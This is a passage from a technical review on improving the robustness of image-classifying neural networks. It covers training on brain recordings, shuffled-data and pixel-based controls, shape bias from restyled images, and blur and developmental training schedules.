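| Study | Brain data | Images classified | Main gain |
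|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mouse V1 | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | About 50% accuracy instead of 20% under the strongest noise |
| Safarani and colleagues | Macaque V1 | Tiny ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 18% higher relative accuracy on corruptions |
| Dapello, Kar and colleagues | Macaque IT | ImageNet | More robust to attack and closer to human behaviour |
| Shao, Ma and colleagues | Human fMRI, seven areas | ImageNet | More robust to attack, especially with later areas |
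| Guo, Choksi and colleagues | Human EEG | Object photographs, 224 × 224 pixels | Up to 8 points under weak attacks |
| Jain and colleagues | Macaque V1, V4 and IT | CIFAR-100, 32 × 32 pixels | Better on 4 of 19 corruptions |

Data from later visual areas seems better for making networks robust to attack. The fMRI results show this most directly. In the EEG study, too, the sensors most closely linked to robustness were slightly forward of those over the earliest visual areas. V1 data is still useful against noise if it guides the right part of the network. According to Jain and colleagues, a 2020 study by Callie Federer and colleagues found that V1 data helped when it guided a network's early layers, but made the network worse than an ordinary one when it guided later layers.

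No study has compared species while keeping everything else the same, so it is unclear whether the larger datasets from mice make up for their cruder vision. Using a model to remove noise from the recordings seems worthwhile for any species, since both studies that compared such a model's predictions with the raw responses found that the predictions worked better.

Li and colleagues argue that a loss based on matching similarities constrains a network more tightly than one based on predicting neurons. Suppose the brain responds equally strongly to two features, while the network responds 100 times more strongly to one than to the other. A prediction task can multiply the weaker feature by 100 and fit the neurons perfectly without changing the network's own representation. The network's similarity table would still differ from the brain's, because it would depend almost entirely on the stronger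 feature. But Safarani and colleagues improved robustness with a prediction task, and nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same recordings.

The best weight for the brain penalty depends on the loss, so a value from one study is of little use in another. Li and colleagues tried weights (α) from 0 to 32 and found that accuracy under noise kept rising as the weight increased. Jain and colleagues tried five weights and kept the one with the highest accuracy on unaltered images. This protects ordinary performance, but it may favour weights too small to improve robustness much.

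The reported losses of accuracy on unaltered images were modest: small for Li and colleagues and 3 percentage points for Safarani and colleagues. But these networks were not very accurate to begin with. The networks in *Monkey upload* reached only about 45% on unaltered images, which Jain and colleagues attribute to the small architecture. Matching one brain area made each round of training take 3.5 times as long, and matching three made it take 5.5 times as long.

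Half of the studies in the table used images of 64 by 64 pixels or smaller, and the gains may not carry over to larger photographs. All the gains are relative to networks without any defence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Through Pretraining on Neural Data*, a student project at Stanford by Liu, reports that by June 2025 the best defended networks were more than 70% accurate on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255. Liu used a frozen model of 32 neurons in mouse visual cortex as the front end of a classifier, and all but one version scored exactly zero against attacks of that size. With so few neurons, this is weak evidence about larger datasets, but 8/255 is about nine times the median change needed to fool the network trained on mouse V1.

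## Control experiments: whether the brain data is what helps

Any extra target in training limits the solutions a network can learn, and this alone can make it more accurate or more robust. A network trained on brain recordings may therefore improve for reasons unrelated to the brain. To test this, researchers train another network on a target that lacks some property of the recordings and measure how much of the gain remains.

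### What shuffling keeps and destroys

The usual control is to shuffle the recordings so that the responses are no longer matched with the images that produced them. The effect depends on how researchers shuffle them. In the earlier example, the three neurons responded to a dog with (3, 4, 0), to a cat with (4, 3, 0) and to a truck with (0, 3, 4).

Researchers can move whole responses between images, so that the dog gets the cat's response, the cat gets the truck's and the truck gets the dog's. Or they can shuffle each neuron separately, which might give (4, 3, 4) for the dog, (0, 3, 0) for the cat and (3, 4, 0) for the truck. The similarities then change as follows:

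| | Dog and cat | Dog and truck | Cat and truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Whole responses moved | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Each neuron shuffled separately | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Moving whole responses keeps the same three similarities but assigns them to the wrong pairs. Shuffling each neuron separately also breaks up the combinations of neurons that fire together, so the similarities change. It preserves only each neuron's set of responses.

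In *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) trained CORnet-Z to classify CIFAR-100 images while also training its first block to match a similarity table from macaque V1. The recordings came from three anaesthetised monkeys that saw 270 natural images. As a control, the researchers shuffled each neuron's responses separately. Matching the real recordings made the network slightly more accurate, but matching the shuffled ones worked almost as well.

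They also built similarity tables from random numbers. In one version, the numbers had the same mean and spread as the V1 responses. In another, the spread was the same but the mean was about ten times as high. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 categories into 20 broader groups, such as small mammals, so the researchers could count how many of each network's errors at least fell within the right group:

| Training target | Errors within the right group |
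|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| Real V1 responses | 23.9% |
| Shuffled V1 responses | 23.9% |
| Random numbers, V1 mean and spread | 23.7% |
| Random numbers, much higher mean | 22.6% |

A rough calculation suggests that the high mean removed the benefit by pushing the network to respond to all images in nearly the same way. The typical cosine between two long lists of random numbers is m² / (m² + s²), where m is their mean and s their standard deviation. This is about 0.42 with the V1 mean of 0.495 and standard deviation of 0.582, but about 0.99 with a mean of 5. The other targets push the network to respond differently to different images. This fits with another finding by Federer and colleagues, that training on V1 made the responses of the network's first layer vary more from image to image.

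In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022) used the same V1 recordings with a different loss, deep canonical correlation analysis (DCCA), which Jain and colleagues later tested too. DCCA raised CORnet-Z's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 47.4% to 52.3%. When the researchers shuffled the responses across images, keeping each response intact, accuracy came within 0.4% of this result, so roughly nine-tenths of the gain did not depend on matching each response to the image the monkeys had seen. The gain was much smaller on a stronger network, ResNet-50, which improved only from 68.1% to 68.6%, and larger penalty weights lowered its accuracy.

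The network trained on the real recordings was more robust than the one trained on shuffled recordings, at least against weak and moderate attacks. Pirlot and colleagues conclude that the details of the brain's representations make a network more robust, while the accuracy gain comes mostly from their general statistics.

This is the best evidence in either study that the content of the recordings matters, but it is not strong. The researchers used only the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel in a single step and often misses smaller changes that would fool the network. The shuffled recordings may also have made the network less robust. Under stronger attacks, networks trained on random numbers were more robust than the network trained on shuffled recordings. Pirlot and colleagues suspect that real responses paired with the wrong images interfere with the representation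 the network is learning. If so, a comparison with shuffled data exaggerates the benefit of real data.

### Whether the brain's own value is the best one

If the statistics of V1 activity matter more than its content, engineers could train networks to match those statistics without any recordings. One candidate is the exponent α described earlier, which measures how quickly the variance falls across the dimensions of a representation and is close to 1 in V1. Nassar and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks constrained to have this value resisted attacks better than unconstrained networks.

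That comparison does not show that the brain's value is special. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, therefore trained networks with a range of values. They added this penalty to the classification loss:

L_spectrum = β × |α − α_target|

α is the network's current value, α_target is the value the researchers chose, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 3, the tenth dimension has a thousandth of the variance of the first, compared with a tenth in V1, so the network uses far fewer dimensions to represent images.

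Fully connected networks that classified handwritten digits were most accurate and robust with values of about 2 to 3. A small CNN trained on CIFAR-10 was most accurate with values below 1 but most robust with values around 3. On handwritten digits, a CNN generally did better with lower values, closer to the brain's. Gerum and colleagues tested only small networks, so the best values for larger ones may differ. But their results show how a network could benefit from a brain-like property and still do better when that property is set to a value not found in any brain.

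### A target computed from pixels

The mouse V1 similarity table that Li and colleagues used in 2019 did better than both a shuffled table and the features of an image classifier. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found a simpler substitute. They took the cosine between two images' pixel brightness values after subtracting the mean. These pixel similarities correlated at 0.83 with the similarities in the V1 table. This is plausible because V1 responds to simple local features, and images with similar pixels share many of them.

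Attias and colleagues then kept the rest of the 2019 method and replaced the V1 similarities with pixel similarities. The network became somewhat more robust to random noise and to one kind of attack, but not to another. The V1 similarities cover a wider range than the pixel similarities, so the researchers next exaggerated the differences with a threshold:

- If the pixel similarity is above T, the target is 1.
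- If it is below −T, the target is −1.
- Otherwise, the target is 0.

They mostly set T to 0.8. In practice, they used values just short of 1 and −1, because the arctanh function in the loss is infinite at those points.

Suppose that four images have only four pixels each, with these values after subtracting the mean:

- A: (1, 1, −1, −1)
- B: (3, 1, −1, −3)
- C: (1, −1, 1, −1)
- D: (−3, −1, 1, 3), the negative of B

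A and B both go from bright to dark. Their similarity is 8 / (2 × √20), or 0.89, so their target is 1. B and C have a similarity of 0.45, so their target is 0. A and D have a similarity of −0.89, so their target is −1. The network therefore learns to represent A and B almost identically and to give B and C unrelated representations, although B and C are somewhat similar.

The threshold matters because without it, a layer could match the pixel similarities perfectly by copying the image. To match the thresholded similarities, the network has to treat very similar images as the same, and a noisy copy of a photograph is very similar to the original. If the photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the noise has one of 0.08, the two images have a similarity of about 0.95, well above the threshold. Attias and colleagues found that the earliest layer was mostly responsible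 for treating such images as the same.

They trained ResNet-18 on greyscale CIFAR-10, as Li and colleagues had, and compared the thresholded target with the V1 target on three tests:

- In the random noise test, they added noise of increasing strength to the images.
- In the transfer attack, they used FGSM to calculate changes that fooled an ordinary network, then applied the same changes to the network under test.
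- In the boundary attack, they started with a large change that caused an error and gradually shrank it, checking that the network still made a mistake.

The thresholded target matched the V1 target on all three. It also worked with colour images and with images from the dataset the network was learning to classify. The main experiments used 5,000 images, but as few as 100 gave a noticeable gain.

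Neither target helped against SimBA, an attack that changes one pixel or one frequency component at a time and keeps each change that lowers the network's confidence in the right answer. The pixel and V1 targets therefore have a failure in common as well as successes, which makes it more likely that they work in the same way.

The pixel method also did worse than three established robust models, including adversarially trained ones, on the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark. Attias and colleagues aimed to show that an engineer could get the benefit of the mouse recordings without recording from mice, not to beat these models.

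They largely succeeded for the mouse V1 table. However, none of their attacks use the network's weights, and the two targets might protect the network differently against an attacker who has access to them. The result is also weak evidence about recordings from later areas such as IT, where two photographs of the same dog in different places could produce similar responses despite having very different pixels.

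### Reliance on coarse structure

Attacks that fooled the pixel-trained networks contained more coarse structure (low spatial frequencies) than attacks on ordinary networks. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues found the same in networks trained on brain data (*Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, 2023). Low spatial frequencies are the broad patches of light and dark that remain in a blurred photograph, while high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges.

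They tested this preference with hybrid images, which combine the coarse structure of one photograph, such as a ship, with the fine detail of another, such as a frog. They varied the frequency at which one photograph gave way to the other, and looked for the frequency at which a network was equally likely to choose either category. A lower value means the network needs less of the coarse photograph's frequency range to choose that photograph's category.

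| Network | Frequency at which the choice switches | Change needed for half of attacks to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.528 | 1.25/255 |
| ResNet-18 trained on mouse V1 | 0.371 | 2.89/255 |
| Ordinary VGG-19 | 0.426 | 1.84/255 |
| VGG-19 trained on macaque V1 | 0.376 | 2.46/255 |

The frequencies are fractions of the highest frequency the image can contain. The attacks had to produce a particular wrong answer, so the changes in the last column are larger than an attacker would need if any wrong answer counted.

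Mouse data shifted the preference more than macaque data, probably because mice see less detail. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues calculate that the neurons in the mouse experiment preferred patterns with about 2.7 cycles of light and dark across the image, compared with 16.3 in the macaque experiment. They suspect that training on the macaque data also gave the network robust features that are not coarse.

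Robust networks trained without brain data relied on coarse structure too. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also reports that units in robust networks match macaque V1 neurons more closely in preferred spatial frequency than units in ordinary networks do. But these are correlations, and the preference could be a side effect of robustness training.

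To test the cause more directly, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues put a fixed blur in front of an ordinary ResNet-18, with no brain data and no adversarial training. The blur made the network more robust to attacks and corruptions on CIFAR-10, though too much blur made it less accurate again. Most of the robust models they tested, except those trained specifically for corruptions, were about as accurate on corrupted images as a blurred network with the same preference for coarse structure. On ImageNet, this preference explained the differences between models less well.

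Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it protects a network only against changes that largely cancel out when averaged. If it averages a patch of 16 pixels, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 shrinks to 0.02, but fog that brightens every pixel by 0.08 still brightens the average by 0.08. An attack that raises half of the pixels and lowers the other half by the same amount disappears. An attacker can still succeed with a coarser pattern, such as one that raises the whole patch, but usually needs a larger change.

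The results on corruptions fit this account. Brain data helped most against noise, which is mainly high-frequency, and less against fog, frost and changes in brightness or contrast. But frequency cannot fully explain these results. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on noise with the same frequencies as fog did not prepare a network for fog, because the arrangement of the patches of fog also matters.

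In the scrambling experiment that Shao, Ren and colleagues ran to explain the fMRI results, a strong preference for coarse structure improved robustness only modestly, which also limits how much this account can explain. A fixed blur is a stronger intervention because it also removes fine patterns when the network is under attack. Reliance on coarse structure therefore seems to explain much of the gain from mouse V1, less of that from macaque V1, and little of that from human fMRI.

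### How responses to unaltered images can help

The earlier cat example can help explain how the brain's responses to unaltered images could teach a network to resist attacks. In that example, a network can recognise cats by their ears or by a faint pattern in their fur. Suppose that the brain uses only the ears, and that two photographs show cats with the same ears but with the pattern reversed in one. The brain represents both as (1, 0), so their similarity is 1. A network that gives both features equal weight represents them as (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their similarity is 0.

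A label-based loss does not penalise this if the network still answers "cat" both times, but the similarity loss is large. If the network reduces the weight of the fur pattern from 1 to 0.1, the similarity rises to (1 − 0.01) / (1 + 0.01), or 0.98. The network then becomes less sensitive to a feature that an attacker could exploit, without being trained on an attack. *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (Pitkow, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a simple linear model. In some conditions, training on brain data makes the model substantially more robust because it learns which changes to ignore.

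The method fails if the ears and the fur pattern always occur together in the photographs, because then no pair reveals which one the brain uses. Adversarial training avoids this problem by altering the fragile features on purpose.

Mineault and colleagues tested the idea in simulations, using a robust network as a stand-in for the brain. They adversarially trained a small CNN, the teacher, on MNIST-1D, a collection of simple artificial signals that a program can generate in any number. They then trained a second network, the student, either on the teacher's labels alone or on the labels and the teacher's similarity tables at three layers. The tables covered only unaltered signals. With the smallest training set, the students reached these accuracies under attack:

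| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and matching the teacher | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Matching closed most of the gap between ordinary and adversarial training, which shows that responses to unaltered inputs can transfer robustness. Adding matching to adversarial training improved accuracy by up to 1%. According to Mineault and colleagues, roughly doubling the computing power used for adversarial training could give a similar improvement.

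The simulation is close to a best case because the teacher was known to be robust and the researchers could measure all its units without noise. In a second simulation, on CIFAR-10, they added noise to the teacher's activity. The benefit of matching shrank as the noise increased and eventually disappeared. Using a digital twin to remove noise from real recordings could therefore determine whether matching helps at all. Mineault and colleagues see only a "rather narrow" direct path from neural data to more robust networks, but they hope that studying the brain will inspire new methods.

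### Controls for a new study

A new study should test every control on the same attacks and corruptions as the network trained on real recordings, because a control can match it on accuracy and still differ in robustness. It should also try several penalty weights for each target. The weight affects robustness, and one that suits the real recordings may be too high or too low for a control.

The following comparisons would rule out the main alternatives:

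- **Shuffled and random targets.** Move whole responses to the wrong images, shuffle each neuron separately, and generate random responses with the same mean and spread. The random responses help to show whether the shuffled ones do harm.
- **Targets computed without a brain.** Use thresholded pixel similarities for V1. For later areas, where pixels are a weaker rival, use the features of an ordinary image classifier.
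- **The twin's borrowed core.** If a digital twin uses a core from another network, train on that core's representations directly. Any robustness that this produces did not come from the brain.
- **A blurred network.** Put a fixed blur in front of an ordinary network and adjust it until accuracy on unaltered images matches that of the brain-trained network.
- **Other values of the brain's property.** If the target is a statistic such as α, test values above and below the one measured in the brain.
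- **Adversarial training.** Test it alone and together with the brain data.
- **More labelled images.** Spend the cost of the recordings on ordinary training data instead. Pitkow derives an exchange rate between the two in his linear model, which depends on how closely the brain's responses relate to the task, how noisy the recordings and labels are, and how much brain data is available.

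## Finding how people and models see differently, and changing the training images to match

Brain recordings are expensive, and the control experiments show that some of their benefit has little to do with the brain. A cheaper approach is to test people and networks on the same carefully designed images, see how their answers differ, and change the training images to reduce the difference. This approach uses people's answers only to diagnose the fault, not to train the network. The best-known example concerns texture.

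### A cat with an elephant's skin

CNNs could still classify pictures after researchers had scrambled the overall shape, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape but have no texture. These findings conflicted with the assumption, once held by many researchers, that CNNs recognise objects by their shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether shape or texture matters more, using images in which the two point to different answers. The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. They kept only pictures that four standard CNNs all classified correctly. Then they used style transfer, an algorithm that gives one picture the surface appearance of another, to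 produce 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of noise. The noise limits feedback between visual areas, which makes the comparison fairer to CNNs that process an image in a single pass. Participants then clicked on one of 16 categories. They were told there was no right or wrong answer.

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either cue:

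shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If an observer gives 30 shape answers, 50 texture answers and 20 answers that match neither, the shape bias is 30/80, or 37.5%. People and networks differed greatly:

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Another ten people were told to ignore the shape and name the texture, but they still often named the shape. One weakness of the measure is that it leaves out answers that match neither cue. There were many of these because both people and networks found a lot of the images hard to recognise.

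### Training on restyled images

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks relied on texture because of their training data. If texture is enough to sort ImageNet photographs, a network can classify them without learning shape. They therefore made Stylized-ImageNet by giving each photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. A picture of a lemur might have the brushstrokes of a seascape, so its texture no longer indicates the category, but its outline mostly remains.

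To check that this worked, they used a network that can only look at patches of 9 by 9 pixels, so it can't learn how distant parts of an object fit together. Its five best guesses included the right answer for 70.0% of photographs in ordinary ImageNet and 10.0% in the restyled version.

Training on the restyled images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Geirhos and colleagues used different style-transfer algorithms for the training images and the cue-conflict images, so the network hadn't simply learned to ignore the effects of one algorithm.

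The restyled network also did better than an ordinary one on most of the distortions that people had been tested on, including noise and low contrast, although it had not been trained on them. Blur was the exception, perhaps because paintings contain much fine detail and many sharp edges. The results on ImageNet-C were less impressive. In the table below, a lower corruption error is better.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet | Corruption error |
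|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Restyled | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network trained only on restyled images had a strong shape bias but no overall advantage on corruptions. It handled noise better than the ordinary network but did worse on most kinds of blur, on brighter images and on JPEG compression, partly because it was much less accurate to begin with. Training on a mix of restyled and ordinary images reduced the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions. Returning to ordinary images at the end of training improved accuracy on unaltered photographs but lost about 60% of the gain on corruptions.

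An engineer could therefore add restyled images to the ordinary training images. The results give weaker support to the explanation Geirhos and colleagues favour, that a preference for shape itself makes a network robust.

### Comparing errors as well as accuracy

A network can become as accurate as people on distorted images and still get different images wrong than people do. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed error consistency, the κ score introduced earlier, to detect this. Suppose two observers are each right on 80% of images. They would agree on 68% by chance, so if they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. Out of 100 images, each gets 20 wrong, and they share eight of those errors, compared with the four expected by chance.

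Small tests give unreliable scores, a problem that *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) addresses. In the example above, a rough calculation that treats the two accuracies as known gives a standard error of about 0.11 with 160 images and 0.04 with 1,280. A difference of 0.02 between two networks could easily be noise unless the test is very large.

People don't agree perfectly with each other either, so we shouldn't expect a network to reach a κ of 1. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, which tests how observers group separate elements of a picture into wholes, the average κ between two people was 0.489.

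### What more data has changed

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) introduced the 17 sets of images in the Model-vs-Human benchmark and used them to compare people with a wide variety of networks, trained on between a million and a billion images. The best networks were already more accurate than people on most of the sets, at least when people saw the images only briefly. But even networks with very different designs and training methods mostly made the same mistakes as each other, and these differed from the mistakes people made. In many cases, training on 10 to 1,000 times as many images brought the networks' errors closer to human ones.

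Newer models have extended their lead over people in accuracy, even to the harder distortions in *LAION-C*. More data has therefore closed most of the accuracy gap on distorted photographs, but it has done much less to make models err on the same images as people, as the low error consistency on *LAION-C* indicates.

Web-scale training data already includes some of the distortions in the older tests, which may explain part of this progress. If so, more data helps partly by adding more varied viewing conditions, which researchers can supply deliberately at much lower cost.

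Scale may even make some differences worse. According to the abstract of *Scaling Laws vs. Neural Laws*, a talk at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, models that match human accuracy on ImageNet use very different visual strategies from people, and the difference grows with scale. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2021 result, because two observers can fail on the same images while relying on different parts of them. *What do visual neural networks learn* (2025) gives the example that networks can still classify an image whose patches have been shuffled, which people find hard to recognise. The article concludes that networks have learned fairly low-level cues that work very well on internet pictures and poorly on many others.

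Some models do make errors similar to people's. On the grouping task in *More Accurate, Less Human*, the strongest frontier models reached error consistencies of 0.54 to 0.59 with people, higher than the average between two people. Accuracy alone did not produce this similarity. SigLIP, a model trained on images and captions, was more accurate than people, but its correct answers correlated at only 0.53 with how easy people found each item, compared with 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. The grouping task is very different from naming distorted photographs, so this result does not show that the same models would make human-like errors on the 2021 tests.

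All these comparisons use a fixed set of images. A stricter test, described later, uses controversial stimuli, images that researchers generate to make two models disagree.

### Training on blurred images

People see blur all the time, because the eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and objects nearer or farther than the one in focus are blurred. ImageNet photographs, however, are mostly sharp. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) suggested that this difference leads networks to depend too much on fine detail.

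They trained eight CNN architectures on ImageNet in three ways:

- **Standard:** only clear images.
- **Weak blur:** 69.4% clear images, 21.3% with a blur of 1 pixel, and a small remainder with blurs of 2 to 5 pixels.
- **Strong blur:** equal numbers of clear images and images with blurs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels.

These figures are the standard deviations of the Gaussian that spreads each pixel over its neighbours, in images 224 pixels wide. The weak-blur mixture comes from data in *The natural statistics of blur* (2016), for which Sprague, Cooper and colleagues tracked people's gaze, their pupils and the distances of objects around them during everyday tasks. Jang and Tong used these data to estimate how blurred an object is just before someone looks at it. The strong-blur mixture more loosely imitates the range of detail between the centre of gaze and the edges of vision.

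Weak blur increased shape bias slightly in all 16 categories. Strong blur increased it to over 60%, still well below the human level. Blur training also improved accuracy significantly on 14 of 19 corruptions, including several kinds of noise and compression that the networks had not seen in training. Strong blur did not help with fog, frost, snow, or changes in brightness and contrast. The networks trained on mouse V1 had similar strengths and weaknesses and also relied on coarse structure.

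The improvement against attacks was small. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 19.6% with strong blur. That limit is about a quarter of one step on the usual 255-step scale. Against an attack with an overall size of 1, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 12.0%.

Jang and Tong also ran the 17 Model-vs-Human tests. Blur training raised accuracy and error consistency with people, and strong blur raised them most. One of the 17 tests uses blurred images, so that test was not out-of-distribution for the blur-trained networks. The blur-trained networks also predicted the responses of macaque V1 and V2 neurons better than standard networks did, even though the monkeys had seen only clear images. Predictions for V4 and IT did not improve.

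The architecture made less difference than the training images. CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections, benefited no more from blurred images than a network without recurrent connections that performed a similar number of operations. Three vision transformers, which resemble the visual system much less than CNNs do, also gained shape bias and robustness. In an exploratory test, Jang and Tong blurred only the outer parts of AlexNet's training images, as in peripheral vision, and this also helped.

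The timing of the blurred images seems to matter more. In earlier work, Jang and Tong had trained networks on blurred images that gradually became clearer. The networks learned to recognise blurred objects, then quickly lost the ability as they came to rely on fine detail. To prevent this, the 2024 study mixed blurred images with clear ones throughout training.

### A training schedule based on infancy

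Babies also progress from blurred to clear vision, but without the same forgetting. Some researchers think this early blur is useful because it forces the visual system to learn how the parts of an object fit together. Children born with cataracts can still have difficulty recognising such arrangements long after surgery, but they missed early visual experience in general, not just the blurred kind.

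Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, turned this idea into a training schedule. They combined published measurements of how vision changes from birth to the age of 25, then processed the training images to match each age. The "developmental visual diet" (DVD) changes three things:

- **Acuity.** The schedule blurs the image less as the simulated child grows older. For an image 224 pixels wide, their formula gives a blur of about 9 pixels for 20/600 vision (seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see at 600) and 0.3 pixels for normal sight.
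- **Colour.** Each image is a weighted average of its greyscale and colour versions, with more weight on colour at later ages.
- **Contrast sensitivity.** The schedule splits each image into patterns of light and dark at different frequencies and removes those too faint for a child of that age.

The threshold for removing a pattern is:

T = P_max × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, t is age in months, and β and λ are constants. When β is 1/10,000 and C is 0, a newborn's image keeps only patterns with at least 1/10,000 of the strongest pattern's power. When λ is 100, the threshold for a 200-month-old with a C of 0.9 is 20 times lower. Unlike blur, this step can keep a sharp edge if the edge is strong enough, while removing faint texture at any scale.

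Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 at three speeds. In the slowest version, the simulated age rose by one month with each pass through the data, reaching 25 years after all 300 passes. It rose by two months per pass in the medium version and four in the fastest, which reached 25 years after 75 passes. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, an ordinary network had a shape bias of 0.34, while the fast, medium and slow versions reached 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90. More time with immature vision reduced accuracy somewhat. On unaltered images, the medium version was 4.3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, while the fast version was 2 points more accurate.

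The medium version also did much better than an ordinary network on 16 kinds of image corruption. When the corruption was severe, it was about twice as accurate under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when image quality was poor, for instance because of missing pixels. As blur increased, its accuracy fell at about the same rate as people's.

The diet's results under attack are less convincing. Accuracy under projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes many small steps, rose from 11% to 39%, but the largest change allowed was 0.001 per pixel, about a sixteenth of the common limit of 4/255. Adversarially trained networks did better against attacks that use the network's gradients. Lu and colleagues also report large gains against "black-box attacks", but these consisted of random noise, which would normally count as a common corruption. The diet's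 practical advantages over adversarial training were that it protected more broadly against corruptions and needed less than a quarter of the computing time.

To test whether order mattered, the researchers shuffled the ages, so the network saw the same range of image quality in random order. Its shape bias was lower than when the ages were in order, particularly in the middle and later parts of training. The ordinary networks had also trained with some random blur, so the gain did not come just from adding a little blur.

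More surprisingly, training on contrast development alone produced a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for acuity alone and 0.85 for all three parts of the diet together. Contrast also contributed most to robustness. Acuity helped with blur and JPEG compression but did little against noise, whereas Jang and Tong found that blur training helped a lot with noise. The forgetting they described may explain the difference, because the strong blur in the diet disappears as training progresses.

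Each of these partial diets was tested on only one trained network, so small differences between them may be due to chance. In similar work by another group, *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) trained networks without labels on videos of objects, using schedules for colour, acuity and the smooth changes that infants see over short periods. Each schedule made the networks more robust to corruptions, and so did the combination.

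### Whether shape bias causes robustness

Blur training and the developmental diet each increased both shape bias and robustness, as Geirhos and colleagues' explanation predicts. But each method also changed which spatial frequencies the network relied on or how strong a pattern had to be for the network to use it. Random noise adds a little power at every frequency, so it hides faint patterns but barely alters strong ones. A network that relies on strong patterns might therefore be robust to noise even if it doesn't recognise whole shapes.

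Fog is a useful test because it reduces contrast but leaves an object's outline in place. Training on strongly blurred images roughly tripled the shape bias of some networks but did not improve their accuracy in fog. The network trained only on restyled images had a shape bias of 81%, but its error in fog was almost the same as an ordinary network's (66.0 and 66.1).

It is also unclear how well the cue-conflict test measures a network's use of shape. Lu and colleagues used another test, IllusionBench, in which the parts of a scene such as a forest or a market form one of 16 shapes, such as a guitar. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled images named the hidden shape only 14.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 36.2% for a network trained on the slow version of the diet. A network can apparently score well on cue-conflict images by using local pieces of outline, without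 putting the whole shape together.

Lu and colleagues also report that three large multimodal models from 2024 and 2025 scored 12% to 21%, worse than their own network. That comparison is less informative because a model could have followed its instruction correctly by naming the scene instead of the shape. Lu and colleagues write that they prompted these models to look for the shape, but the instruction in their methods only asks for the best of the 1,000 ImageNet labels.

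The evidence suggests that shape bias and robustness are more likely to be two results of the same training than cause and effect. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to raise shape bias without changing the network's sensitivity to frequency, contrast or noise.

### The ecological vision hypothesis

Jang later helped develop a more general explanation in *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, a 2026 article in the *Annual Review of Vision Science*. The article proposes that people learn to see robustly because they often encounter difficult viewing conditions, and that networks trained under similar conditions should become more robust and more human-like. If so, much of the brain's advantage comes from experience rather than wiring, and engineers can reproduce that part with ordinary networks.

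Research beyond blur also supports this approach. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*, a 2021 study, found that networks trained on noisy images matched activity in people's visual areas better than other networks did. *Ecological data and objectives align deep neural network representations with humans* argues for training data and goals closer to the brain's, in response to reports that networks become worse models of human vision as they improve on standard benchmarks.

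Training on unnatural distortions sometimes helps models more than training on natural ones. In Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), *Better Models Through Worse Images*, people watched heavily blurred or noisy pictures gradually become clearer until they could name the object. The researchers then measured how much blur or noise AlexNet and VGG-19 could tolerate on the same task after different kinds of training. Training on blur gave the broadest gains, helping with both blur and noise. Training on artificial noise, which people rarely see, helped more than training on realistic snow, fog and rain, and it brought the models closest to people in which images they found difficult. Milder noise was much less effective.

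Jang and Tong's results support the same conclusion. Their weak-blur mixture, which they based on measurements of everyday vision, had only a small effect on shape bias, while the stronger and less realistic mixture had a large one. Severe damage to the training images, whatever its source, may force a network to stop using fragile features. That would still be useful to engineers, but it would weaken the claim that networks need to train under the particular conditions people experience.

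The 2026 article suggests a more distinctive prediction of the hypothesis, that networks would become even more human-like if they could learn the three-dimensional shapes of objects and scenes. Blurring photographs or adding noise to them cannot teach networks these shapes.

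## Training on human judgements of similarity, category and relevance

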